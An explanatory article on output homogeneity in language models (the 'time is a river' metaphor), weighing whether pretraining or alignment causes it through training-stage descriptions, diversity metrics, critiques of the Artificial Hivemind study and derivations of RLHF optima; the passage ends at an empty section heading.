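# Output homogeneity in language models: does it begin in pretraining or in alignment?

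## What does it mean to ask where homogeneity comes from?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to give the same few answers to questions that have many good ones. Researchers call this output homogeneity. The usual example is that most models, when asked for a metaphor about time, reply that time is a river. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for such a metaphor, fifty times each, and river metaphors were the largest group of answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of that paper's evidence but agree that models favor the river metaphor, which appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models.

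Nothing in the request favours rivers. Time can also be compared to a thief, a sculptor or a weaver, and the same models occasionally make those comparisons. There are two main explanations for the preference. One is that it comes from alignment, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The other is that it comes from pretraining, the much longer first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Jiang and colleagues left the question open. The disagreement is hard to state exactly because it depends on what each stage of training does and on what it means for a model to "prefer" an answer.

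### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage starts with the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) from the previous stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and the intermediate models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole sequence in *Olmo 3*.

The model is first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and other sources. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. Nobody marks any continuation as good or bad at this stage.

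Mid-training continues the same training on a smaller, more selective mix, in this case 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, then extends the length of text it can handle. The result is the base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions.

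The mid-training mix deliberately includes some instructions with answers and some worked reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also lists instruction-formatted data as a typical ingredient of mid-training, though it notes that the term has no standard definition. So a base model has often seen assistant-like text already, and a narrow preference in its outputs need not come from ordinary web pages.

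Everything after the base model is post-training, which many papers call alignment. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example instructions and their answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 2.3 million such examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers. The answers in those examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version, which answers directly, starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

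The next stage is preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 uses DPO, with roughly 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct.

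The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. The Olmo team also applied this step to the base model without SFT or DPO, and called the result RL-Zero. RL-Zero gives researchers a rare chance to see what reinforcement learning does on its own.

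### What a model's "answer" is

A model at any of these stages defines a probability distribution over texts. As Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set it out, the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Software produces a reply by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it to the text. Replies that compare time to a river all count as the answer "river", even if they share no sentences, so the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities.

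Two settings change what comes out without changing the model. The first is temperature. The model computes a raw score uᵢ for each token i, and the software converts the scores to probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

where t is the temperature. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling so that they sum to one. Take three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At t = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at t = 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%.

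The second setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.9, the third candidate is dropped and the other two rise to 67% and 33%. Holtzman and colleagues introduced this method because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text when sampling included the tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens that top-p discards.

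Neither setting changes the order of the tokens that remain at a given step. Temperature also does little to a distribution that is already very peaked. A token with 99% probability against a single rival's 1% still has 91% at t = 2. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* calls the temperature setting useless on heavily post-trained models, which slightly overstates the arithmetic but fairly describes the experience. Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p 0.9, which trims only the tail. A low temperature setting therefore does not explain the rivers.

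### One model, many models, and generations of models

Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within a single model from similarity between different models. Either can occur without the other. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, named gouda in all eight runs, while the other models tended towards cheddar, so its answers were repetitive but unusual among the models. Conversely, a hundred models could each spread their answers over the same twenty cheeses in the same proportions. Each model's answers would look varied, but consulting a second model would add no further variety.

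Repetition within a model could come from something specific to that model's training, but similarity across models needs a cause that affects all of them, such as shared data, similar methods or copying.

The narrowing is usually called mode collapse, where a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) traces the term to generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model. Mode collapse is different from model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the degradation of generative models as developers train each new generation on more and more machine-generated data.

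A bell curve shows how model collapse works. If we draw n points from the curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process with each new curve, every refit multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/n). With n = 100, less than 1% of the original variance is left, on average, after 500 rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the end state as a distribution concentrated at a single point.

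Model collapse develops over generations of models, whereas mode collapse describes one model's answers and could occur in a model that had never seen machine-written text. The two can still interact. When SFT examples come from other models, as with Olmo 3, the new model may learn their narrow range of answers.

### Four things post-training might do

Suppose a finished assistant answers a prompt with "river" far more often than anything else, and we compare it with its base model. Post-training *introduced* the convergence if the base model gives "river" little probability under any reasonable prompt. It *amplified* the convergence if "river" was already the base model's most common answer and its lead grew. It left the convergence *unchanged* if the base model was just as narrow.

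The remaining possibility is that post-training *revealed* it. In this case, the base model has a latent convergence. It gives varied answers to a plain prompt but settles on the river when the prompt looks like the start of a helpful reply, or after a little fine-tuning has taught it the format of an answer.

Whether post-training amplifies homogeneity or reveals it in a given case depends on how one prompts the base model, and no prompt is neutral. A base model continues documents, so a bare line about time could open a poem, a joke or a school exercise, and the model's answers will reflect that mixture. A prompt that imitates an assistant narrows the mixture before any post-training has happened. Two researchers could therefore test the same base model with different prompts and reach different conclusions about the role of post-training.

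A training stage's role can also differ from one question to the next. Parikh asked successive stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 to pick a word. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%. SFT appears to have introduced this answer, although zero in 199 is compatible with a true base-model rate of about 1%.

### Which answer, and how strongly

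The river example contains two facts that are easy to confuse. Rivers are the dominant answer, meaning the one the models give most often. The answers are also concentrated, meaning that the most common answer, whatever it is, has most of the probability. The table gives an invented example of one base model post-trained in two ways.

| Answer | Base model | After recipe A | After recipe B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
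| River | 40% | 88% | 11% |
| Thief | 20% | 11% | 88% |
| Weaver | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Thirty others, equally likely | 30% in all | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Chance that two replies give the same answer | 21% | 78% | 78% |

Recipe A cubes every probability in the base column and rescales, which is what a temperature of one third would do to a single draw from this list. It uses no information about time or rivers and would sharpen any list of answers in the same way. The river's lead therefore comes entirely from pretraining, while post-training accounts for the whole jump from 40% to 88%. Either stage is a defensible answer to where this model's homogeneity originated, because the question can mean where the river's lead came from or what made it so dominant.

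Recipe B might be a set of training examples full of thieves. It produces exactly as much concentration as recipe A, so a researcher who measured only how similar the replies are could not tell the two apart. In a third case, a base model answers "river" 88% of the time, and post-training replaces "river" with "thief". The concentration was already there before post-training, which changed only the answer.

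Real measurements can separate the two facts. For each category, Parikh made a shortlist of the most common answers across all 105 models and looked up the probabilities that open base models assigned to them. Each base model ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the favourite ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but its share of the shortlist's probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. This resembles recipe A, but only partly, because the test compares only shortlisted answers, and in about a third of the categories the base model ranked a different one first.

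### What the two accounts predict

On concentration, the alignment account predicts that base models give varied answers under fair prompting, that this variety falls during post-training, and that the size of the fall depends on the recipe. Karouzos and colleagues hold a version in which the composition of the training data determines where the fall occurs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the objective, arguing that it follows naturally from maximising expected reward. The account is less definite about which answer becomes dominant. Its strong form predicts that the dominant answer comes from the fine-tuning examples or the raters' tastes, so different examples or raters would produce a different one. In a weaker form, the base model already favours that answer and post-training only strengthens the preference.

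Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, defend the pretraining account, arguing that models learn homogeneity in pretraining and that alignment reveals or magnifies it. For the dominant answer, this account predicts that the right prompt will make the base model produce it, that fine-tuning will bring it out even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it, and that it will be hard to train a model to favour an answer foreign to the base model. For concentration, it predicts that a well-chosen prompt will make a base model's answers nearly as narrow as an assistant's, though post-training may add to the effect. However, they also found that the answer that dominates in the base model does not always dominate after alignment, which complicates the account. They suggest that a base model may have several competing favourites, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data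 determines which one appears.

Both accounts are consistent with recipe A. They differ on whether base models' outputs are already concentrated under a fair prompt, and on how easily post-training can make a new answer the most likely one.

Where homogeneity comes from affects whether developers could fix it with new post-training data or algorithms. If post-training causes it, gentler post-training could restore the base model's variety, though in the invented example that would still leave rivers at 40%. If the base model is already narrow whenever it answers as an assistant, gentler post-training would recover little, and developers would have to change the pretraining data or train the model towards answers it does not already favour.

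## How is homogeneity measured, and how good is the evidence for it?

The invented table of rivers and thieves listed an exact probability for every answer. Researchers usually have differently worded replies instead, and must decide how alike they are before measuring concentration. Some group the replies by answer and count each group. Others compare the wording, or use another model to compare the meaning. These methods can rank the same two sets of replies in opposite orders.

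### Counting answers

The most direct method is to label each reply with the answer it gives. If the answers are single words, a program can do this by exact match, as in Parikh's census of 105 models. Metaphors need a human or machine reader who can recognize that "the hours flow past us" also compares time to a river.

Given the labels, one can report the share of the most common answer, and also the Shannon entropy

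H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answer i. Entropy is zero when all the replies give the same answer and highest when all the answers are equally common. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it is an effective number of answers: ten equally common answers give exactly 10. The base model in the invented table has 33 different answers but an effective number of only about 10, because thirty of them are rare. After either recipe the effective number is about 1.5, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares and not on which answers have them.

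Labelling requires judgement about what counts as a separate answer. If a reader counts oceans and tides as "river", the effective number falls even though the replies are the same. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of output variety, handles this with a classifier trained on human judgements. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the classifier predicts whether two outputs are functionally equivalent, and the score is the number of distinct classes. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.81 for this classifier, which means that it scores a random equivalent pair above a random non-equivalent pair 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

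### Comparing wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. One way to compare two texts is by their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share two of their four distinct word pairs ("time is" and "is a"), so their similarity is 0.5. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like a stream" share none, so their similarity is 0, even though they use the same metaphor and the first two sentences use different ones.

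Another common measure, distinct-n, pools all the replies and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. The two sentences "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six word pairs, four of them different, so they score 0.67. Twenty-five copies of each contain 150 word pairs, still only four of them different, and score 0.03. The score falls only because there are more replies, since the mix of answers is the same. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) avoids pooled ratios for this reason, because it compares 50 model samples with only about three human responses. It instead averages the Jaccard similarity over pairs of replies, using four-character sequences because Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words.

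### Comparing embeddings

Most recent studies use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For n replies with vectors z₁, …, zₙ, the mean pairwise cosine similarity is

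S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Suppose two river replies have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.7 to a thief reply. The mean over the three pairs is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.77. To compare two models, researchers average over pairs made up of one reply from each model.

An average of this kind can hide how the replies are arranged. With the same two similarities, a set of 50 replies in which 40 are rivers and 10 are thieves has a mean of 0.835. A set of 50 replies that are all rivers, but worded loosely enough that every pair has a similarity of 0.835, has the same mean even though it contains one idea instead of two.

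The Vendi Score uses the whole pattern of similarities instead of their average. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022) as an effective number of dissimilar items, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) sets out the steps. One builds an n × n table of the similarities between all the replies, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues of the table, λ₁ to λₙ, show how much of the replies' spread lies in each independent direction. They add up to one, so one can treat them as shares and compute the exponential of their entropy:

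Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two replies with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Their score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 2 if they are completely dissimilar. The river and thief replies have a similarity of 0.7, so their eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15 and their score is 1.53.

The Vendi Score separates the two sets of 50 replies, but it gives the higher score to the set with less variety in ideas. The set with 40 river replies and 10 thief replies scores 2.5, while the set with 50 loosely worded river replies scores 2.9, because many small differences in wording add up to more than one difference in content.

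Similarity measures also give conflicting results on real replies. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied 25 measures to replies from different models. On a normalised scale, embedding similarity was highest at 0.905, while BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap, were 0.341 and 0.505. Human annotators rated one pair of replies with high embedding similarity only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

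The choice of embedding model matters as well. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the Vendi Scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With one for style they were 3.3 and 1.57, so the machine-written essays had about half the variety. (Because the essays cover many topics, the choice of topics probably accounts for much of the variety in meaning in both groups.)

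Embeddings are still better than n-grams for measuring diversity of content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that content-based measures agreed with diversity ratings more often than form-based measures did, although a language model produced the ratings. But a change in the average similarity between embeddings is hard to interpret. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which counts the distinct claims in replies, also computed mean cosine similarity for comparison. The mean fell by 0.2 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which, according to the paper, can be interpreted only as some increase in variety.

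### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence for homogeneity, a paper by Jiang and colleagues, relies on mean pairwise cosine similarity. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

The team began with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept 37,426 short English queries. GPT-4o then picked out the 26,070 that allow many good answers, and these open-ended queries make up Infinity-Chat. They include requests for jokes, mottos, essay questions and advice. Three people judged each query in a sample of 100, and the majority rated 89 of the queries open-ended. About a third of the individual judgements were that a query had more than twenty reasonable answers.

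For the main experiment, the team took 100 of these prompts and sampled 50 replies per prompt from each model. The main results cover 25 models, and the appendix covers more. The vectors came from OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small.

Within a single model, the average similarity of replies to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, replies to unrelated prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

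Rewording a prompt made little difference to how similar the replies were. The team had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 30 prompts in four ways each and collected replies from 42 models. Average similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same wording and 0.781 between replies to different wordings of the same prompt. Replies were also nearly as similar for prompts that at least one judge thought had more than twenty good answers (0.800) as for the other prompts (0.837).

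To find out whether one could tell the models apart, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 replies to each prompt, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had produced them. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

The time metaphors were the paper's main example. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the replies appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The October 2026 revision describes these more cautiously as two visually prominent regions.

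The paper only lists pretraining data, alignment, memorisation, contamination and generalisation as possible causes. It could hardly distinguish between them because the team had not yet tested models without instruction-following abilities. They name such tests as a next step, to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

One part of the study bears on a possible cause of homogeneity. The team collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared them with scores from reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among replies that people rated about equally. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models assign different scores to equally good answers and so lead the trained model to overvalue one of them. This could well happen, but their result is weak evidence for it, because correlations tend to fall when only similarly rated replies are kept, even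 if the scorer is just as accurate. The result also doesn't show that different reward models prefer the same answers, which would have to be true for the argument to explain why different language models give similar answers.

### One dominant metaphor, not two clusters

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the two-cluster claim by labelling what each reply compares time to. They used their own 750 replies, from newer models, and 2,150 replies from 43 models that the original team had shared. Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the replies, assigned nearly all the labels. A separate instance relabelled 100 replies from each set without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a river was present in all 100 of the newer replies and 98 of the older ones.

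The most common vehicles in the newer set are rivers (80.5% of replies), sculptors (18.4%), pickpockets (16.4%) and weavers (13.6%), out of 37 in all. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies give several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that give only one, rivers account for 85.1%, pickpockets 5.2% and weavers 3.9%. The older replies are even more lopsided, with rivers in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

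So there is no second cluster, at least in content. The two-dimensional plot helps explain the mistake, because its axes capture only about 18% of the variation in the older embeddings. Automatic clustering methods usually found many more than two groups, though the number depended heavily on their settings, and some coarse settings returned two. The labels are stronger evidence because they come from the text alone.

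The corrected result shows less variety, since one answer with 80 to 90% of the replies is more concentrated than two competing clusters. It also makes the question of origin simpler to state, because there is only one dominant answer to trace back to the base model.

Labels have problems too, however, because the measured variety depends on how replies with several metaphors are counted. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted every vehicle (the thing a metaphor compares its subject to) in every reply, the effective number of vehicles was 6.23. Among replies with a single metaphor, it was 1.86. Most of the apparent variety came from a few models that tend to offer several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 vehicles never appeared as the only metaphor in a reply. Comparisons between models therefore need to count these multiple-metaphor replies in the same way for each model.

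Time is also an unusually favourable topic. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics. They then used a model to assign each of 100 replies per topic to one main idea.

| Topic | Mean similarity within a model | Share of the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change | 0.850 | 72% | 1.6 |
| Time | 0.854 | 68% | 1.6 |
| Love | 0.769 | 41% | 3.3 |
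| Food | 0.741 | 24% | 4.3 |
| Nature | 0.789 | 23% | 4.9 |

Of the twelve topics, time has the highest mean similarity, and its most common idea has the second-largest share of replies. Averaged over all the topics, the most common idea has 39% of the replies. This is a strong preference for a question with so many possible answers, but much weaker than the river example suggests. The measures in the table again give conflicting results, as replies about nature have a higher cosine similarity than replies about love but contain more ideas.

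### How similar are two different ideas?

Replies to the same prompt share a topic, a language, a format and much of their vocabulary, whatever idea they express. The similarity of replies to unrelated prompts, 0.1 or 0.2, is therefore an unfair baseline for judging a score of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer one in the similarity between replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

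They built the baseline from the original team's replies in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm clustered the replies by their embeddings, and they compared replies from different clusters. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 labelled the idea in each reply.

| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 32% |
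| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 20% |

Most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 therefore comes from the replies answering the same question. Two replies can pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that cosine similarity predicts whether two replies share a labelled idea with a median AUC of 0.727. This is better than chance, but in more than a quarter of comparisons, cosine similarity would score a pair with different ideas above a pair that shares one.

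The models repeat ideas more than the fairer baseline would explain, but by a much smaller margin than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, even with min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety. This is about twice the rate for pairs from different clusters and three times the rate for pairs with different labelled ideas.

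The baseline is somewhat uncertain. The clusters come from the same embeddings that supply the similarities, which is partly circular, and for 34 of the 50 prompts the procedure imposed a fixed five clusters. Clusters that are too fine would split one idea into several and raise the baseline. All the replies also came from language models, so if the models share a style of writing about a given topic, that style is part of the baseline. Both overly fine clusters and a shared style would make the surviving effect look smaller than it is.

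The count of eight models among the 50 most similar replies is also hard to call high or low. If the models were completely interchangeable, 50 replies drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. If each model's answers were fully distinctive, all 50 would be expected to come from a single model. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 different people, or for 25 models that were varied by some agreed standard.

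### The missing human comparison

Neither team has a usable set of human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that chooses the river in 80% of its replies might be faithfully reproducing the habits of the people whose writing it learned from. It might also be much narrower than they are, and we can't tell which without human answers to compare.

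Creativity tests also provide some evidence of homogeneity. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett, who gave standard tests to people and to language models. The models' answers were considerably more alike than the people's, even after allowing for differences in the structure of the responses. This supports the general claim of homogeneity, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be for open-ended requests like those in Infinity-Chat.

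Human answers could help trace the origin of homogeneity by showing whether a base model already exaggerates the preferences of human writers, but they could not show what post-training then does to those preferences.

### Which measures can support a claim about origin?

Comparing a base model with an assistant is harder than comparing two assistants, because a base model's replies often go off topic or are unusually long or short. This lowers their similarity even when the preferred answer is the same.

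A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a base model gives 40 metaphors about time, with an average similarity of 0.83 to one another, and 10 irrelevant replies, with a similarity of 0.11 to everything else. The mean over all 50 replies is 0.57. If post-training then teaches the model to stay on the subject without changing its choice of metaphors, the mean rises to 0.83. A researcher who saw only the two means would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the metaphors much less varied.

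| Measure | Can it identify the dominant answer? | What can change it when the mix of answers stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of each labelled answer | Yes | Finer or coarser labels; menus of answers |
| Entropy of labelled answers | No | Finer or coarser labels; menus of answers; sample size |
| N-gram overlap | No | Wording and length; for pooled ratios, sample size |
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | No | Staying on topic, format, style |
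| Vendi Score | No | The same, plus sample size and the choice of embedding model |

Only the labelled shares identify the dominant answer, so only they can support a claim about where it came from. Entropy over the same labels can support a claim about how concentrated the answers are. For both measures, researchers have to use the same labels and sample size for the base model and the assistant, and report how many replies gave no valid answer. If the answers are short enough, researchers can read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling, as Parikh did with the shortlisted words.

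Embedding measures can still detect a change between two stages of training, especially if the replies are similar in length and format. But they cannot show on their own whether the model has more or fewer ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for more original metaphors, the embedding measures rose but the number of ideas did not change significantly.

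## Which answers do the training objectives favour?

Each stage of training adjusts the model's weights to improve a single number, called the objective, or the loss if lower is better. We can work out mathematically which distribution of answers would give the best possible value. Real training never quite reaches that distribution, but we can use it to tell whether a stage pushes the model towards a particular answer, towards fewer answers, or neither.

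A small example is enough for most of the arguments. Suppose that 50% of the texts that could follow a prompt about time compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver.

### Pretraining reproduces the mix in the data

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy. The loss on each token of the training text is −ln of the probability the model assigned to it, so the loss rises from zero at probability 1 to very large values near probability 0. Because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, its token losses sum to −ln of the probability of the whole text.

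Let p(y) be the share of answer y in the data and q(y) the model's probability for it, and suppose for simplicity that each answer has only one wording. The average loss is then

L = −Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data.

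In the example, a model that assigns probabilities of 50/30/20 has an average loss of 1.03. A model that gives "river" too much probability, at 78/17/5, has a loss of 1.26. A model that always answers "river" has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to the thief texts, which do occur. An ideal base model, sampled repeatedly at temperature 1, would therefore be exactly as varied as the population of texts that fit the prompt.

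This is the best theoretical argument for the alignment account, since the pretraining loss doesn't favour the most common answer beyond its share of the training text. But a base model's output can still be homogeneous if the text it learned from is. If 90% of the texts that fit a prompt mention a river, an ideal base model will mention one 90% of the time. That percentage is also of texts, not people, so a famous line about time and rivers is counted again each time someone reprints it.

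The context matters too, because p is the distribution of texts given everything before them. Suppose a bare line about time could open many kinds of document, of which 10% are replies by an assistant. Rivers appear in 90% of those replies and in 30% of the other documents. The ideal base model then answers "river" 36% of the time after the bare line and 90% of the time after a prompt formatted as an assistant's conversation. This would be a latent convergence in a model that had minimised its loss perfectly. The pretraining account is therefore compatible with the cross-entropy argument if the training data contain narrow regions of this kind.

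Repeated text has a similar effect, because the loss treats copies like any other text. If 50 of 100 texts are river texts, and 100 further copies of one of them are left in the data, river texts make up 150 of 200, or 75%.

The effects of finite data and limited capacity are harder to judge. The objective does not reward raising the probability of an answer that never appears after similar contexts, so rare answers may get less probability than they would with an infinite corpus. However, cross-entropy penalises near-zero probabilities so heavily that a model too small to fit the data tends to spread its probability too widely. Requests for metaphors are also such a small part of the trillions of training tokens that a model could give them too narrow or too wide a range of answers with almost no effect on its average loss.

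Truncated sampling can only narrow the output. If each of the 33 answers in the earlier table were a single token, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would drop ten of the thirty rare ones and raise the river from 40% to 44%. A longer answer remains possible only if truncation keeps every one of its tokens, so an answer that begins with an unusual word may disappear.

### Supervised fine-tuning has the same loss and narrower data

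SFT also minimises cross-entropy, so the trained model would ideally match the example answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if each prompt has only one example answer, a sufficiently flexible model minimises the loss by giving that answer a probability of one.

In practice, a model sees each example only a few times and doesn't memorise them all, so its answers to a new prompt depend on patterns across the answers to similar training prompts. If the training data had a thousand differently worded requests for a metaphor about time, each with a single answer, and those answers were split 50/30/20 among three metaphors, the model would still learn to answer in those proportions. If one assistant wrote all thousand answers and used a river in 90% of them, the model would learn to answer "river" 90% of the time. SFT can therefore change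 both which answer is most common and how concentrated the answers are, in either direction, depending on the examples.

Dierking and colleagues tested an extreme case. They fine-tuned three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two options, one for each end of a cultural value (such as individualism or collectivism), and the training examples always chose the same end. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that end on nearly all held-out questions. They also did so on topics absent from the fine-tuning data.

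The shift occurred even when the starting model leaned towards the opposite option, so here the dominant answer came from the examples rather than the earlier training. But the data were one-sided by design, and there were only two options. An ordinary instruction dataset contains many kinds of answer, and its effect on any one open question is much less predictable.

### The optimum of reward training

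RLHF replaces the example answers with a score r(y) for each answer y. Maximising the score alone would push the model towards whatever the reward model rates highest, including nonsense that happens to fool it. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, normally a copy of π from before this stage of training. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

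Finding the best π takes only a little algebra. Writing out the KL term and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its sum over all answers, Z. If we call that distribution π*, the objective is

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is a constant and the second is never positive, so J is highest when π equals π*. For a prompt x, the optimum is

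π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from an online textbook, derives it in similar steps. DPO has the same optimum.

To see what the formula does to variety, divide the probability of one answer, a, by that of another, b. Z cancels, leaving

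π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

So the odds between two answers are their odds in the reference model times a factor that depends on the reward gap and β.

If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 for any β, so even with a weak penalty, good answers that start in the ratio 50/30/20 keep that ratio. Their absolute probabilities can still rise. Suppose the reference model gives irrelevant text half the time and splits the other half 25/15/10 among the three metaphors. If every metaphor gets a reward of 1 and irrelevant text gets 0, then at β = 0.1 the irrelevant text almost vanishes. The river metaphor rises from 25% to almost 50%, but its odds against the thief metaphor stay the same.

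If instead the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that answer gets a probability of 73% at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 0.02. Weakening the penalty alone makes the higher-reward answer nearly certain, even though the difference in reward is small.

The table applies both rules to the three metaphors. In the last two columns, the thief earns 0.1 more than the others.

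| Answer | Reference model | Equal rewards, any β | Thief ahead by 0.1, β = 0.1 | Thief ahead by 0.1, β = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | 50% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Thief | 30% | 30% | 54% | 98% |
| Weaver | 20% | 20% | 13% | under 1% |

The thief answer becomes more likely than the river answer only when β is below 0.1 / ln(50/30), or about 0.20, because the difference in reward then outweighs the reference model's preference. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since the optimum depends only on the ratio between them. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

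### Small preferences, large majorities

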